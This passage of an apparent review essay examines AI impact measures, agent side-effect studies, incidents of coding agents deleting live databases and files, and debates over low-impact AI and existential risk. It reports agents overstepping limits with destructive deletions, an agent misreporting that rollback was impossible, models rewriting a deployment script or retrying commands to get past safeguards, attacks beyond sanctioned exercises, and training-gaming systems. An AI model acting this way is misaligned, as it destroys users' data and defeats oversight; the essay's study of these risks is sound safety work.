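| | Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| | Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 44.6 |
| | Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 46.2 |
| | No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | |
| Pendragon Rising | Always the default | 0% | 250.0 | |
| | Target 5% | 6.1% | 316.2 | 287.6 |
| | Target 10% | 8.2% | 332.2 | 300.6 |
| | Target 15% | 12.0% | 343.3 | 324.0 |
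| | No penalty | 30.0% | 435.0 | |

The violation rates stayed close to the targets in both games. In the first game, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much reward as the agent with no penalty and committed 41% fewer violations. Reward fell more in the second game, where a 10% target cut violations by 73% and reward by 24%.

The violation rates are poor evidence of how well the overseers measured anything, since CCO would approach its target with almost any penalty. The rewards are better evidence. CCO earned more than the random mix in five of the six settings, which suggests that the overseers' scores helped the agent choose when to be cautious. This evidence is still weak, because rewards in the first game varied between runs by roughly as much as they differed between CCO and the random mix. Running CCO with a constant penalty would have tested directly whether the scores helped,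 but Overman and Bayati don't report such a run.

The overseers also had instructions to look for five named kinds of wrongdoing, so the games can't show how CCO would handle a danger nobody had named. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 labelled the violations, and those labels determined both the losses and the default, so the default was harmless by definition. If all five options involved a killing, the least bad one would still have a loss of zero. Any violation the labelling model overlooked would also be missing from the results.

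In a separate coding test, where weaker models reviewed a stronger model's work, the rate of unwanted outcomes stayed within four percentage points of every target.

### A gridworld with seasons

To compare CCO with ordinary AUP, Overman and Bayati built a 10-by-12 grid inhabited by eight species. An agent has to cross the grid to reach a goal, and it does harm if it enters an occupied square. Creatures are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both agents used a true AUP penalty, with one auxiliary goal for each species and staying still as the default. One agent kept λ fixed at 0.2, while the other adjusted it with a target of harm on 22.5% of steps.

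Over five runs of 1,000 steps, the two agents did harm about equally often, on 22.5% of steps with λ fixed and 22.9% with CCO. The agent with CCO earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with λ fixed. Its rate of harm varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared with 1.3.

Overman and Bayati also ran both agents for 70 steps from the same starting point in each season:

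| Season | Agent | Harm | Longest wait, in steps | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed λ | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | CCO | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed λ | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | CCO | 55 | 12 | 36 |

CCO did less harm than the fixed λ in summer but nearly three times as much in winter (55 against 19). The winter increase is real, because the harm score already counts the creatures in each square. Overman and Bayati call it the correct trade-off, since each square holds fewer creatures in winter and the agent gains more by exploring. Over both seasons, the harm totaled 116 for CCO and 107 for the fixed λ. CCO did not control this total, because its loss recorded only whether a step did any harm. When harmful steps became rare in winter, λ fell and the agent took more risks.

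### Counting what agents change

CCO can respond only to harms that somebody counts. Several studies from 2026 counted the unwanted changes that agents made during ordinary work without an impact penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) had six agents use older Windows programs, including dental and hospital record systems, by reading screenshots, clicking and typing as a person would. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) studied permanent damage by having small models work in nine kinds of database.

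| Study | What counts as a side effect | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | A change outside the set that the user authorized | 5.5% to 25.9%, depending on the model |
| Reintjes and colleagues | An unexpected change to the monitored files, database rows or application state, or a wrong result reported as a success | 0% to 35.7%, depending on the model |
| Qu and colleagues | An unauthorized action that changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive | 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the model and the software that runs it |
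| Kaya and colleagues | A loss of protected records that the database's own recovery functions can't undo | 0% to 15%, depending on the database |

The rates aren't comparable, because only the last definition requires the change to be permanent. Under the first, an unrequested comment on a support ticket counts as much as a cancelled series of meetings.

In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included an unauthorized change. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fit the description. Any change the agent makes before asking which email the user meant counts as unauthorized. Without the ambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. Requiring agents to ask for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage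 points.

An agent can also avoid side effects by achieving almost nothing. In tests by Reintjes and colleagues, GPT-5.4 caused none when given expert-written instructions, but it completed only one of the 28 jobs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 with the same instructions and caused side effects in three. In one run, an agent added a new patient and reported success, although it had saved the wrong insurance number. Each agent tried each job only once per set of instructions, so these counts are rough.

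The software around a model can affect how often an agent oversteps more than the choice of model does. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, which had more freedom to act in these tests.

Telling an agent what it may change can greatly reduce unauthorized changes. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks each. With the original requests, the agents made changes outside the permitted scope on 13, 54 and 24 tasks. They made none after the researchers added a statement of that scope. The effect may be smaller in other settings. On 76 hand-picked tasks, Qu and colleagues raised one model's rate from 0% to 17.1% by removing such a statement. In a larger set where they also varied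 other features of the tasks, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

However, a statement of scope is a list, and impact measures were meant to replace such lists. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their test works only where somebody can list the boundaries before the run. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people often can't anticipate side effects such as an unrequested item in a shopping cart, so the verifier needs a separate check of the agent's whole record. This check could supply the losses that CCO needs, but it would find an unwanted purchase only after the agent had made it.

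The database study shows how much the harm from a mistake depends on the environment. Apache Cassandra saves a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and none of the 432 trials on it ended in a permanent loss of protected records, compared with 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. To score a deletion correctly, an impact measure would need to account for how the database handles recovery, which fits Osogami's point that an action's harm depends on the state.

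These percentages overstate the damage in some ways. In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, and one task had told it to remove everything not on a list, which didn't include the copy. The test setup also prevented MySQL from rebuilding the data from its log of changes.

Kaya and colleagues also found that at least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report from the agent, usually because it had run out of turns. A method such as CCO would therefore have to inspect the database to determine what the agent had done.

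## The record of deployed agents and limits on how long they act alone

Researchers can restore a test database after an agent deletes it, but the loss of real data depends on whether a copy exists and whether anyone can access it. An impact measure would have had to account for both conditions in several well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026.

### Deletions and backups

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses run by Jason Lemkin. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, this happened during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to the agent not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database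 changes.

Scoring this deletion correctly required knowing that the database was live and that a rollback could restore it. If the agent really believed that a rollback was impossible, the penalty would have been too high, which is the safer error. The penalty would have been too low if the agent had mistaken the live database for a development copy. The baseline was easy to choose because doing nothing was safe and was what Lemkin had asked for.

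In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups and led to a 30-hour outage. The agent had found an access token stored on the user's machine. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, had created the token only to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete stored data.

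Railway later recovered all the data. According to the company's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, but the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in its interface. So the customer and the agent both had good reason to think the data was gone.

The impact also depended on how the agent sent the command. A customer who deleted the same data from Railway's dashboard could undo it for 48 hours, but the programming interface (API) that the agent used deleted it immediately. Suppose an auxiliary goal is to read last month's bookings, with a value of 1 that is multiplied by 0.9 for each extra step. The penalty for deleting the data from the dashboard would be 0.1, because the agent could restore it in one step. The penalty for deleting it through the API, with no known backup,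 would be 1. An agent that had learned its estimates from the dashboard would have underestimated the API penalty by a factor of ten.

AUP's penalty on gains in power wouldn't have helped much either. The token was already on the disk and the agent could have picked it up at any step, so picking it up hardly changed what the agent could achieve.

On November 4, 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the professor, William Baude of the University of Chicago, recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. AUP measures what the agent can still do, so a backup outside the agent's reach wouldn't have lowered the penalty. Penalizing a recoverable deletion too heavily is again the safer error, and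 probably a common one, because the backups that survive an agent's mistake tend to be those the agent can't reach.

Cross also describes a case of the opposite error from September 2026. A user had told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change only a test copy of a project. Because of a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another, the agent misread where the copy ended and deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. If the agent mistook these files for part of the disposable copy, a penalty calculated from its own model would have been close to zero.

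Some losses seem to have been lasting. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster postponed the premiere, and TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* put the loss at hundreds of days of work. To score the deletion's impact, the agent would have had to know that no other complete copy existed.

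### How often agents take irreversible actions

These incidents made the news because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents do such damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, and calculating a rate would also require the number of times agents were used.

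Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through Anthropic's public API. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Claude classified the calls and judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, irreversible. About 80% of the sampled calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none.

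At the average rate, an agent that made 500 calls a day would take four irreversible actions daily. Most would be harmless, since the category includes sending an email to a customer. A more serious limitation is that Claude judged each call from its context alone, which may not include the facts about backups that determine whether a call like the one at PocketOS is reversible. Anthropic also couldn't link the calls into sessions, so it couldn't detect damage from a combination of harmless steps, and it couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

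Developers test for destructive actions before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which models worked in realistic email, messaging and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and files that were easy to confuse. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must stop and ask the user. The table shows how often some of the unwanted outcomes occurred. The categories have different denominators, so their rates don't add up to the total.

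| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

With the policy, the older model took no destructive actions, but it disrupted services about as often as before. Despite its zeros, Astra doesn't always respect limits. OpenAI also had it redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of these turns, about one in 1,600, for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, a severity level that includes deleting cloud data without asking. In one of these turns, a safeguard blocked Astra from deploying unreviewed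 code, and Astra rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception. Anthropic similarly reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

### What developers use instead of impact measures

Replit, Railway, Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on permissions, confirmation, ways to undo a change, and monitoring. None of the safeguards they describe in these accounts is a formal impact measure.

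Permissions limit what an agent can damage. After the SaaStr incident, Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically and built a mode in which the agent can only plan. Railway already offered tokens that work for a single project, but the token at PocketOS covered the user's whole account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design hadn't made the right choice obvious.

Other safeguards make actions reversible, so nobody has to predict whether an action can be undone. Abdelwahab describes the aim as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway now delays every deletion through the API by 48 hours, and also delays deletion of the backups. A copy always exists during those two days, so an agent doesn't need to know whether there is one. Somebody still has to notice the deletion in that time, and the delay doesn't help with leaks.

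Confirmation works only if people pay attention to the requests. Claude Code asks users to approve every action by default, but Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may work well for a slow mistake in a piece of code, but a deletion that takes nine seconds is too fast for anyone to interrupt.

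The closest thing to an impact measure is Auto-review, part of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A second model judges certain commands before they run and blocks any it considers unsafe. The overseers in Overman and Bayati's method also assess actions in advance, but Auto-review doesn't assign a penalty that a task's value could outweigh. When OpenAI tested how models respond to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did.

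OpenAI also monitors whole sequences of actions, including the model's written reasoning, and its internal system alerts staff who can stop the work. This can catch harm that builds up over many steps, though sometimes only after part of it has happened.

### Raising the limit one action at a time

Osogami proposes that regulators use the record of past behaviour to decide how long an agent may act alone. He calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low, and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low.

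Designers first remove any action that is dangerous by itself. If all sequences of T − 1 of the remaining actions have proved strongly acceptable in practice, agents may take T actions in a row. After that, a human must step in, and the agent can continue only under careful supervision. If sequences of T actions also prove very safe over time, the limit can rise to T + 1. Osogami compares this to existing rules on computing power, where a good record for models trained with 10²⁴ operations might justify accepting models trained with 10²⁵.

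An appendix gives the reasoning more formally. Let g(z) be the unknown danger of a sequence z, which is acceptable if g(z) is zero or less. The main assumption is that similar sequences are about equally dangerous, so the danger of two sequences differs by at most the distance between them. Then if a known sequence z₀ has g(z₀) ≤ −ε, every sequence within ε of it is acceptable. For example, if distance is the difference in length and ε is 1, adding one action to a sequence with a danger of −1 can raise its danger to 0 at most.

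The formal argument does not permit a chain of such small extensions to continue regardless of danger. It shows only that the longer sequences are acceptable, and they need a record of their own before the limit can rise again. But a clean record doesn't show how much safety margin remains. Suppose the danger starts at −1 and each action adds 0.001. Every sequence of up to 1,000 actions is acceptable, and the record may stay clean throughout. A regulator who took that record as proof of a wide margin would raise the limit again, to 1,001, with no warning that the margin had gone.

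The result also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as API calls and interactions with people or machines. An agent that reasoned at length and then sent an email would use one action. Agents working together need a joint count. Otherwise, with a limit of ten, one agent could take six actions and pass the results to a second agent that takes six more, for a total of 12 without either exceeding the limit.

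Osogami therefore represents their joint behaviour as an action graph, which shows how the agents' actions depend on each other, and applies the same rule to the size of the graph. A central controller can track the graph's size, but independent agents would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. This could matter in practice, because when OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol very hard security problems, 43% of the runs it examined included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% for Astra.

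Under one version of the scheme, a developer would submit three things to a regulator:

- A description of the actions the agent may take by itself.
- The longest sequence it may take before a human intervenes, and how the developer measures length.
- Evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as test results and performance records.

The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. The list of actions and the limit would depend on the type of agent, so they would differ between an agent that controls physical devices and one that mainly writes documents. The agent could keep its own count and shut down at the limit. Developers who broke the rules would face legal penalties. Osogami concedes that malicious users could still exploit loopholes, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent halts when it should.

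### Length is a loose proxy for danger

Osogami claims that longer sequences of actions let an agent achieve more, and so give it more ways to do harm, but not that every longer sequence is more dangerous. With 100 possible actions, there are 10,000 sequences of two actions and a million sequences of three.

Some evidence suggests that agents are more likely to exceed their authority over longer chains of tasks. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, on chains of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without notice. The agents exceeded their authority in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks and 19.7% of samples with twelve, though never with severe consequences. If the risk per task had stayed constant, the rate for twelve tasks would have been about 14%. The excess may be partly chance, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring that a longer chain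 is safe from results on a shorter one.

Time was a much poorer predictor of the model's behavior. When OpenAI gave Astra a simulated time budget, the model tried to work around a warning in 17.2% of runs with four minutes and 15.0% of runs with a year. This comparison is weak, however, because the model used less of its time in the year-long setting.

The deletion at PocketOS shows how short a damaging sequence can be. The agent read a token from a file and used it to call an API. The case undermines a premise of Osogami's proposal, that designers can define an agent's actions in advance even where they can't define the state of the world. PocketOS didn't know that its token permitted deletions, so any list of actions it submitted would have been wrong. Osogami could fairly reply that designers should have excluded the deletion as individually dangerous, and that the proposal is about human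 extinction and not lost bookings, but neither reply shows that designers can define an agent's actions correctly in advance.

A single action can also contain many others. If the agent that deleted 48,000 files used one command, a count of commands would record one action. Osogami expects developers to define actions and length so that their agents can do useful work. The same incentive would lead them to pack as much as possible into each action.

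Autonomy is also just one of the properties that make an agent risky. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by their autonomy, their efficacy, the complexity of their goals and the generality of their abilities. A limit on how long an agent acts alone directly restrains only its autonomy. For example, an agent that sorts photographs for ten thousand steps is probably safer than one that runs a power station for ten steps.

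The proposal also ignores the state in which a sequence starts. Osogami defends this by assuming the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that the starting state stops mattering after enough steps, but accepts that real environments are rarely like this. One reason is that some actions are irreversible, since a broken vase stays broken however many steps follow. The assumption therefore fails for irreversible damage, which is the kind that makes a limit necessary.

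The stricter alternative requires a sequence to be acceptable from every starting state that people would normally encounter without the agent. A similar standard for databases would rule out any sequence that deletes important records, because some ordinary databases have no backup. Osogami admits that the requirement may look overly conservative, but argues that the starting state may not matter much in practice.

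### Three million clean runs

The proposal depends on evidence that shorter sequences are very safe, and testers can calculate how many runs this requires. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This equals 5% when pn is about 3. So after n runs with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

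To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean runs. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. Several of OpenAI's tests of Astra and dots found no failures, and the same calculation gives the highest failure rate that each result leaves plausible:

| Test | Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dots respond to an explicit change in permissions | 17 | 16% |
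| Dots handle 500 emails, a third of them attacks | 100 | 3% |
| Dots receive misleading hints about what to do | 151 | 2% |
| Astra redoes a turn of a coding task, with no flag at the highest severity | 54,218 | 0.0055% |

The last limit, about one in 18,000, applies only to behaviour that the monitor would judge to be part of a broader harmful plan, and only under the conditions of the test. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, and in 9.6% of the runs Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be under evaluation. The count also leaves out any cases the monitor missed.

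Small changes in conditions can greatly change how an agent behaves. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A clean record under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave under another.

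A popular product could accumulate three million runs. That is seven and a half times the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people, that Anthropic studied between October 2025 and April 2026. But the users, tasks and models would all change while the evidence accumulated. The count would also restart at each new length, so raising a limit from 1 to 1,000 actions one at a time, with three million runs at each stage, would take about three billion runs.

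For existential risk, even one failure in a million runs would be far too many. If a million people each started one run a day, there would be about one failure a day on average. Testing for that failure rate would also be intolerable, because three million runs at that rate have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

Osogami recognises that testing for existential risk in the real world could do irreversible harm. In a footnote, Osogami suggests treating an agent as strongly acceptable if it shows no *symptoms* of unacceptable behaviour for a certain period. This is more practical, since symptoms can appear long before a catastrophe. But Osogami objects to impact measures because nobody can list the features that would reliably reveal an existential danger, and the record of action sequences needs such a list too, since somebody has to decide what counts as a symptom.

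Developers sometimes have to reassess a record that looked good. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. If those ratings matched Osogami's two grades, the agent could keep its current limit but not get a longer one.

### Agents that are always on

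Osogami writes that the proposal would slow the growth of autonomy, as intended. Since then, agents have come to work alone for longer. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though half of all turns in early 2026 lasted less than about 45 seconds. OpenAI's dots, which it described in September 2026, handle recurring work across email, text messages and the chat service Slack, and often delegate parts of it to other agents.

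A dot's sequence of actions has no natural end, so a regulator would have to decide which kinds of human contact restart the count. A user's new request might restart it even if the user never looked at what the agent had already done. Anthropic argues against rules that prescribe particular forms of oversight, such as approving every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anybody safer. It prefers to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would bear the cost of stricter rules, but its data on automatic approval suggest that people stop checking individual actions as they gain experience.

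Limiting how many actions an agent can take between reviews requires fewer checks than approving every action, though the number could still be large. If an always-on agent took 2,000 counted actions a day, somebody would have to review its work 20 times a day with a limit of 100, or 200 times with a limit of 10. Osogami's proposal assumes that people supervise the agent carefully once it reaches the limit, which becomes less likely as the number of reviews grows. Raising the limit would make careful review more realistic, but the regulator would first need evidence that the longer sequences are safe.

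## Whether a working measure would reduce existential risk

Even if researchers solved the problems with baselines, hidden states and penalty strength, and had a measure that gave every catastrophic plan a high score and most useful plans a low one, it isn't obvious how much safer the world would be. Nobody can test this directly, so the evidence consists of researchers' judgements, many from forum discussions between 2018 and 2022, when agents were far weaker than they are now. They disagree mostly about how an existential catastrophe would happen. A measure that restrains one agent helps most if the danger is one agent doing something drastic.

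### Two identical strawberries

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, proposed a task for an advanced AI: put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular level, and do nothing else. Naiff and Goel use this task to explain the purpose of low impact. An AI that managed it would be powerful, because the task is far beyond existing technology. It would also be steerable, because it did what people asked, and safe, because it did nothing harmful along the way. An impact measure is supposed to enforce the "nothing else" condition.

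The strawberries are worthless in themselves, but the hope is that people could ask the same AI for one powerful action that does matter, such as one that gives them more time to make later systems safe. However, a machine that can copy a strawberry cell by cell can probably copy other things too, and it may still exist after the task is done. AUP would penalize the AI for building it if the machine helped with many auxiliary goals. So the task may have no low-impact solution, or only one in which the AI dismantles its own tools.

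### A penalty during training

Matthew Barnett, writing on the Alignment Forum, listed four ways an impact measure could help, though he did not claim that it was an especially promising area of research. One is limiting an AI to a single task. Another concerns an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, where a penalty might distinguish giving people true information from rearranging the world to give it.

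An impact penalty could also be temporary, starting strong while an AI is still learning what people value and weakening as the AI gathers evidence. At first the AI might do the laundry and the dishes, and much later it might run a company. But somebody would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and an AI that had confidently learned the wrong values would lose its penalty while people still needed it.

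Barnett also suggested using the penalty only in training and testing. Training searches through a huge number of possible systems and may find one that pursues a goal of its own instead of the intended one, which could do damage before testing was finished. This worry looks more practical now, since Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises.

Barnett found it hard to imagine exactly how this would work. The penalty would have to become part of the goal the system itself pursues, so he pictured models built around an explicit optimizer whose goal people could read. Large language models aren't built like that. Removing the penalty at release is also a problem, because tests of a system with the penalty don't show what it would do without it.

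The last item on the list is clearer thinking, the benefit that most excited Turner in 2020. Work on AUP had led to a formal account of why power is useful for so many goals, and to the surprising result that an agent could avoid side effects by preserving its ability to pursue one random goal. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone deploying an impact measure. Barnett objected that research on almost anything clears up some confusion, so the argument doesn't show that impact research deserves priority.

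### Is it easier than teaching an AI human values?

In 2019 Oliver Habryka recommended a $30,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for Turner's research, even though he thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he saw as the core problems. He admired how Turner had gone about learning the field, and other researchers he trusted were enthusiastic. Habryka added that he hadn't studied the area closely enough to put much weight on his own view, so his doubt deserves less weight than the arguments other people gave when Turner asked the forum to explain such pessimism.

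A user called Vaniver answered that splitting a problem in two helps only if the halves can be solved separately. Vaniver thought someone who already knew how to align an AI would probably use an impact measure, but that solving impact first wouldn't help solve the rest of alignment. An agent whose goal wildly overvalues some outcome will accept even a correctly calculated penalty to get it.

Daniel Filan argued that running any important computer program shifts the weather and the timing of people's days, and eventually changes which children are born. To ignore such differences, a measure would have to describe the world much as people do when they judge what matters. Filan suspected that this would take about as much human input as teaching the AI human values, and that designers who had provided that input could use the values directly instead of an impact measure.

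Naiff and Goel agree that an AI that had fully learned human values wouldn't need an impact measure, because those values would already count against harmful side effects. They still expect impact to be easier to learn, partly because people agree about it more and partly because the measure has to be accurate only for plans near the limit. If an agent rejects any plan with an impact above 5, it will reject a disaster whether the measure scores it at 200 or at the correct figure of 1,000. A similar error in a model of human values could change which plan the agent ranks highest.

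The dangerous error is giving a disaster an impact score below 5, because an agent that searches hard for plans that do well on its objective will tend to find such a disaster if one exists. Abram Demski, another researcher who replied to Turner, worried about this. When a penalty blocks one harmful strategy, the agent moves to the nearest one that isn't blocked. A slightly wrong penalty might even make the agent's overall objective worse than it was without one.

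Demski preferred mild optimization, in which the agent doesn't push its objective to the extreme. In one version, quantilization, the agent picks at random from its better plans instead of taking the best. If one of 1,000 plans is catastrophic and scores highest, an ordinary agent always chooses it, while an agent that picks at random from the top 100 chooses it 1% of the time. Demski conceded that a mild optimizer could cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one.

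Krakovna shared Filan's concern about weather and air molecules, and thought it was a mistake to insist that a measure contain no information about human values. In her view, it only has to be easier to design than a full account of those values. She expected choosing a good set of auxiliary goals to be hard, but probably not as hard as writing that account. This position seems the most reasonable, but it gives up some of the original appeal, because a designer who relies on human input about what matters can't also claim that the measure will work when the AI has badly misunderstood people.

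### Safe enough for what?

Wei Dai, whose answer to Turner drew on a similar doubt, pointed out that AUP aims to prevent catastrophes, not side effects in general, so an agent that is safe in this sense may still do serious harm. It would be worth using only for work that reduces existential risk, where the benefit could justify smaller harms, and not for inventing a better widget or helping someone get ahead in life. Someone would have to enforce that limit.

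A later reply offered the SafeLife experiments as counterevidence, while admitting that they were very different from the real world. The experiments do show AUP reducing ordinary damage. In 2020 Turner estimated a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, as long as the agents were less capable than people. That estimate doesn't cover the powerful agents that could cause a catastrophe, and Dai's point still applies to them.

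If Dai is right, a working measure would be a specialised tool. It would not reduce the risks from AI that people use for everyday work, which some researchers think are the main danger.

### Losing control without a drastic act

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection with Turner in 2018. He expected AI to make the world change faster and faster, until people had to rely on it to get anything done and no longer understood where things were going. He asked "in what sense do the terrible situations involve higher objective impact" than the intended ones. A world that AI transforms for the better also changes enormously.

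*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how such a decline might happen. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure quickly. It is easier, for example, to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make investors feel influential than to give them influence. People would correct the worst distortions for a while. Eventually the corrections would be too complicated for people to design, and the systems designing them would also be optimizing for something easy to measure. There might be no moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong.

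An impact measure would do little to prevent this decline, because much of it consists of changes that the agents' tasks require. Suppose a firm replaces its accountant with an agent that keeps perfect books and has no side effects. The firm still has one fewer job that gives a person some say in how it is run.

The essay's second half is more favourable to impact measures, since it concerns systems that seek influence, which AUP tries to penalize. Christiano warned that training might produce such systems by accident and then fail to remove them. Such a system has good reason to perform well in training so that it gets deployed. If the training score included an impact penalty, the system would also keep its measured impact low for as long as people's trust was useful to it. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then set off failures in many automated systems at once,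 with people too dependent on them to recover.

Turner answered the 2018 objection by arguing that a limit on each agent would still slow things down. He said that no single agent could change the world much, and that a sudden jump in one agent's abilities would be less surprising. He also suggested that low-impact oracles might help people solve the rest of the alignment problem. He acknowledged that acting on an oracle's answers wouldn't itself be low-impact, and hoped to find a way around that.

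Christiano did describe a situation where low impact would be just what people need. In it, humanity can build an AI that transforms the world but has decided not to, and mainly worries about doing so by accident. He thought this quite unlikely, but allowed that it might be the best hope for someone very pessimistic about other approaches.

Later writers have developed the idea of gradual loss. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until they pass critical thresholds. None of these harms looks existential by itself. Kulveit and others (2025) describe people losing influence over the economy, culture and government as AI becomes the better choice for one role after another.

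Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts leave out resistance. The feedback loops in these accounts only make things worse, whereas people notice what is happening to them and react, sometimes violently. Their reactions depend as much on what they believe as on the facts, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore expects AI's course to branch or reverse, and suggests that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause the worst upheavals before it arrives.

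This makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but it does little to strengthen the case for impact measures, because a penalty on an agent can't prevent a conflict that people start over what they expect from AI. The criticism also applies less well to Christiano's essay than to the two accounts it was aimed at. His essay includes popular reform movements and states that slow AI down, but the reforms are badly directed and the states fall behind economically and militarily. The historical cases in Jedlička's paper are analogies, which he describes as mainly heuristic, so they can't establish which side would win.

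### Many agents that each stay under the limit

Turner hoped that a good measure would keep the total impact of several agents from exceeding the sum of their individual limits. Even with such a measure, that sum could be large. If 10,000 agents are each allowed to take over 0.01% of a government's decisions from humans, together they could take over all of them.

Under an inaction baseline, the combined impact of several agents can be greater than the sum of their measured impacts. Suppose either of two agents could write all the news for a town. If the first does nothing, the second writes it, so the first agent's work makes no measured difference. The same is true of the second. Both agents receive a penalty of zero, even though the town's reporters are out of work.

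The baseline also moves as the world changes. Suppose new agents reduce the share of decisions that people make by 5% each year. After 20 years that share is only about 36% of what it was, though no year-on-year comparison shows a fall of more than 5%.

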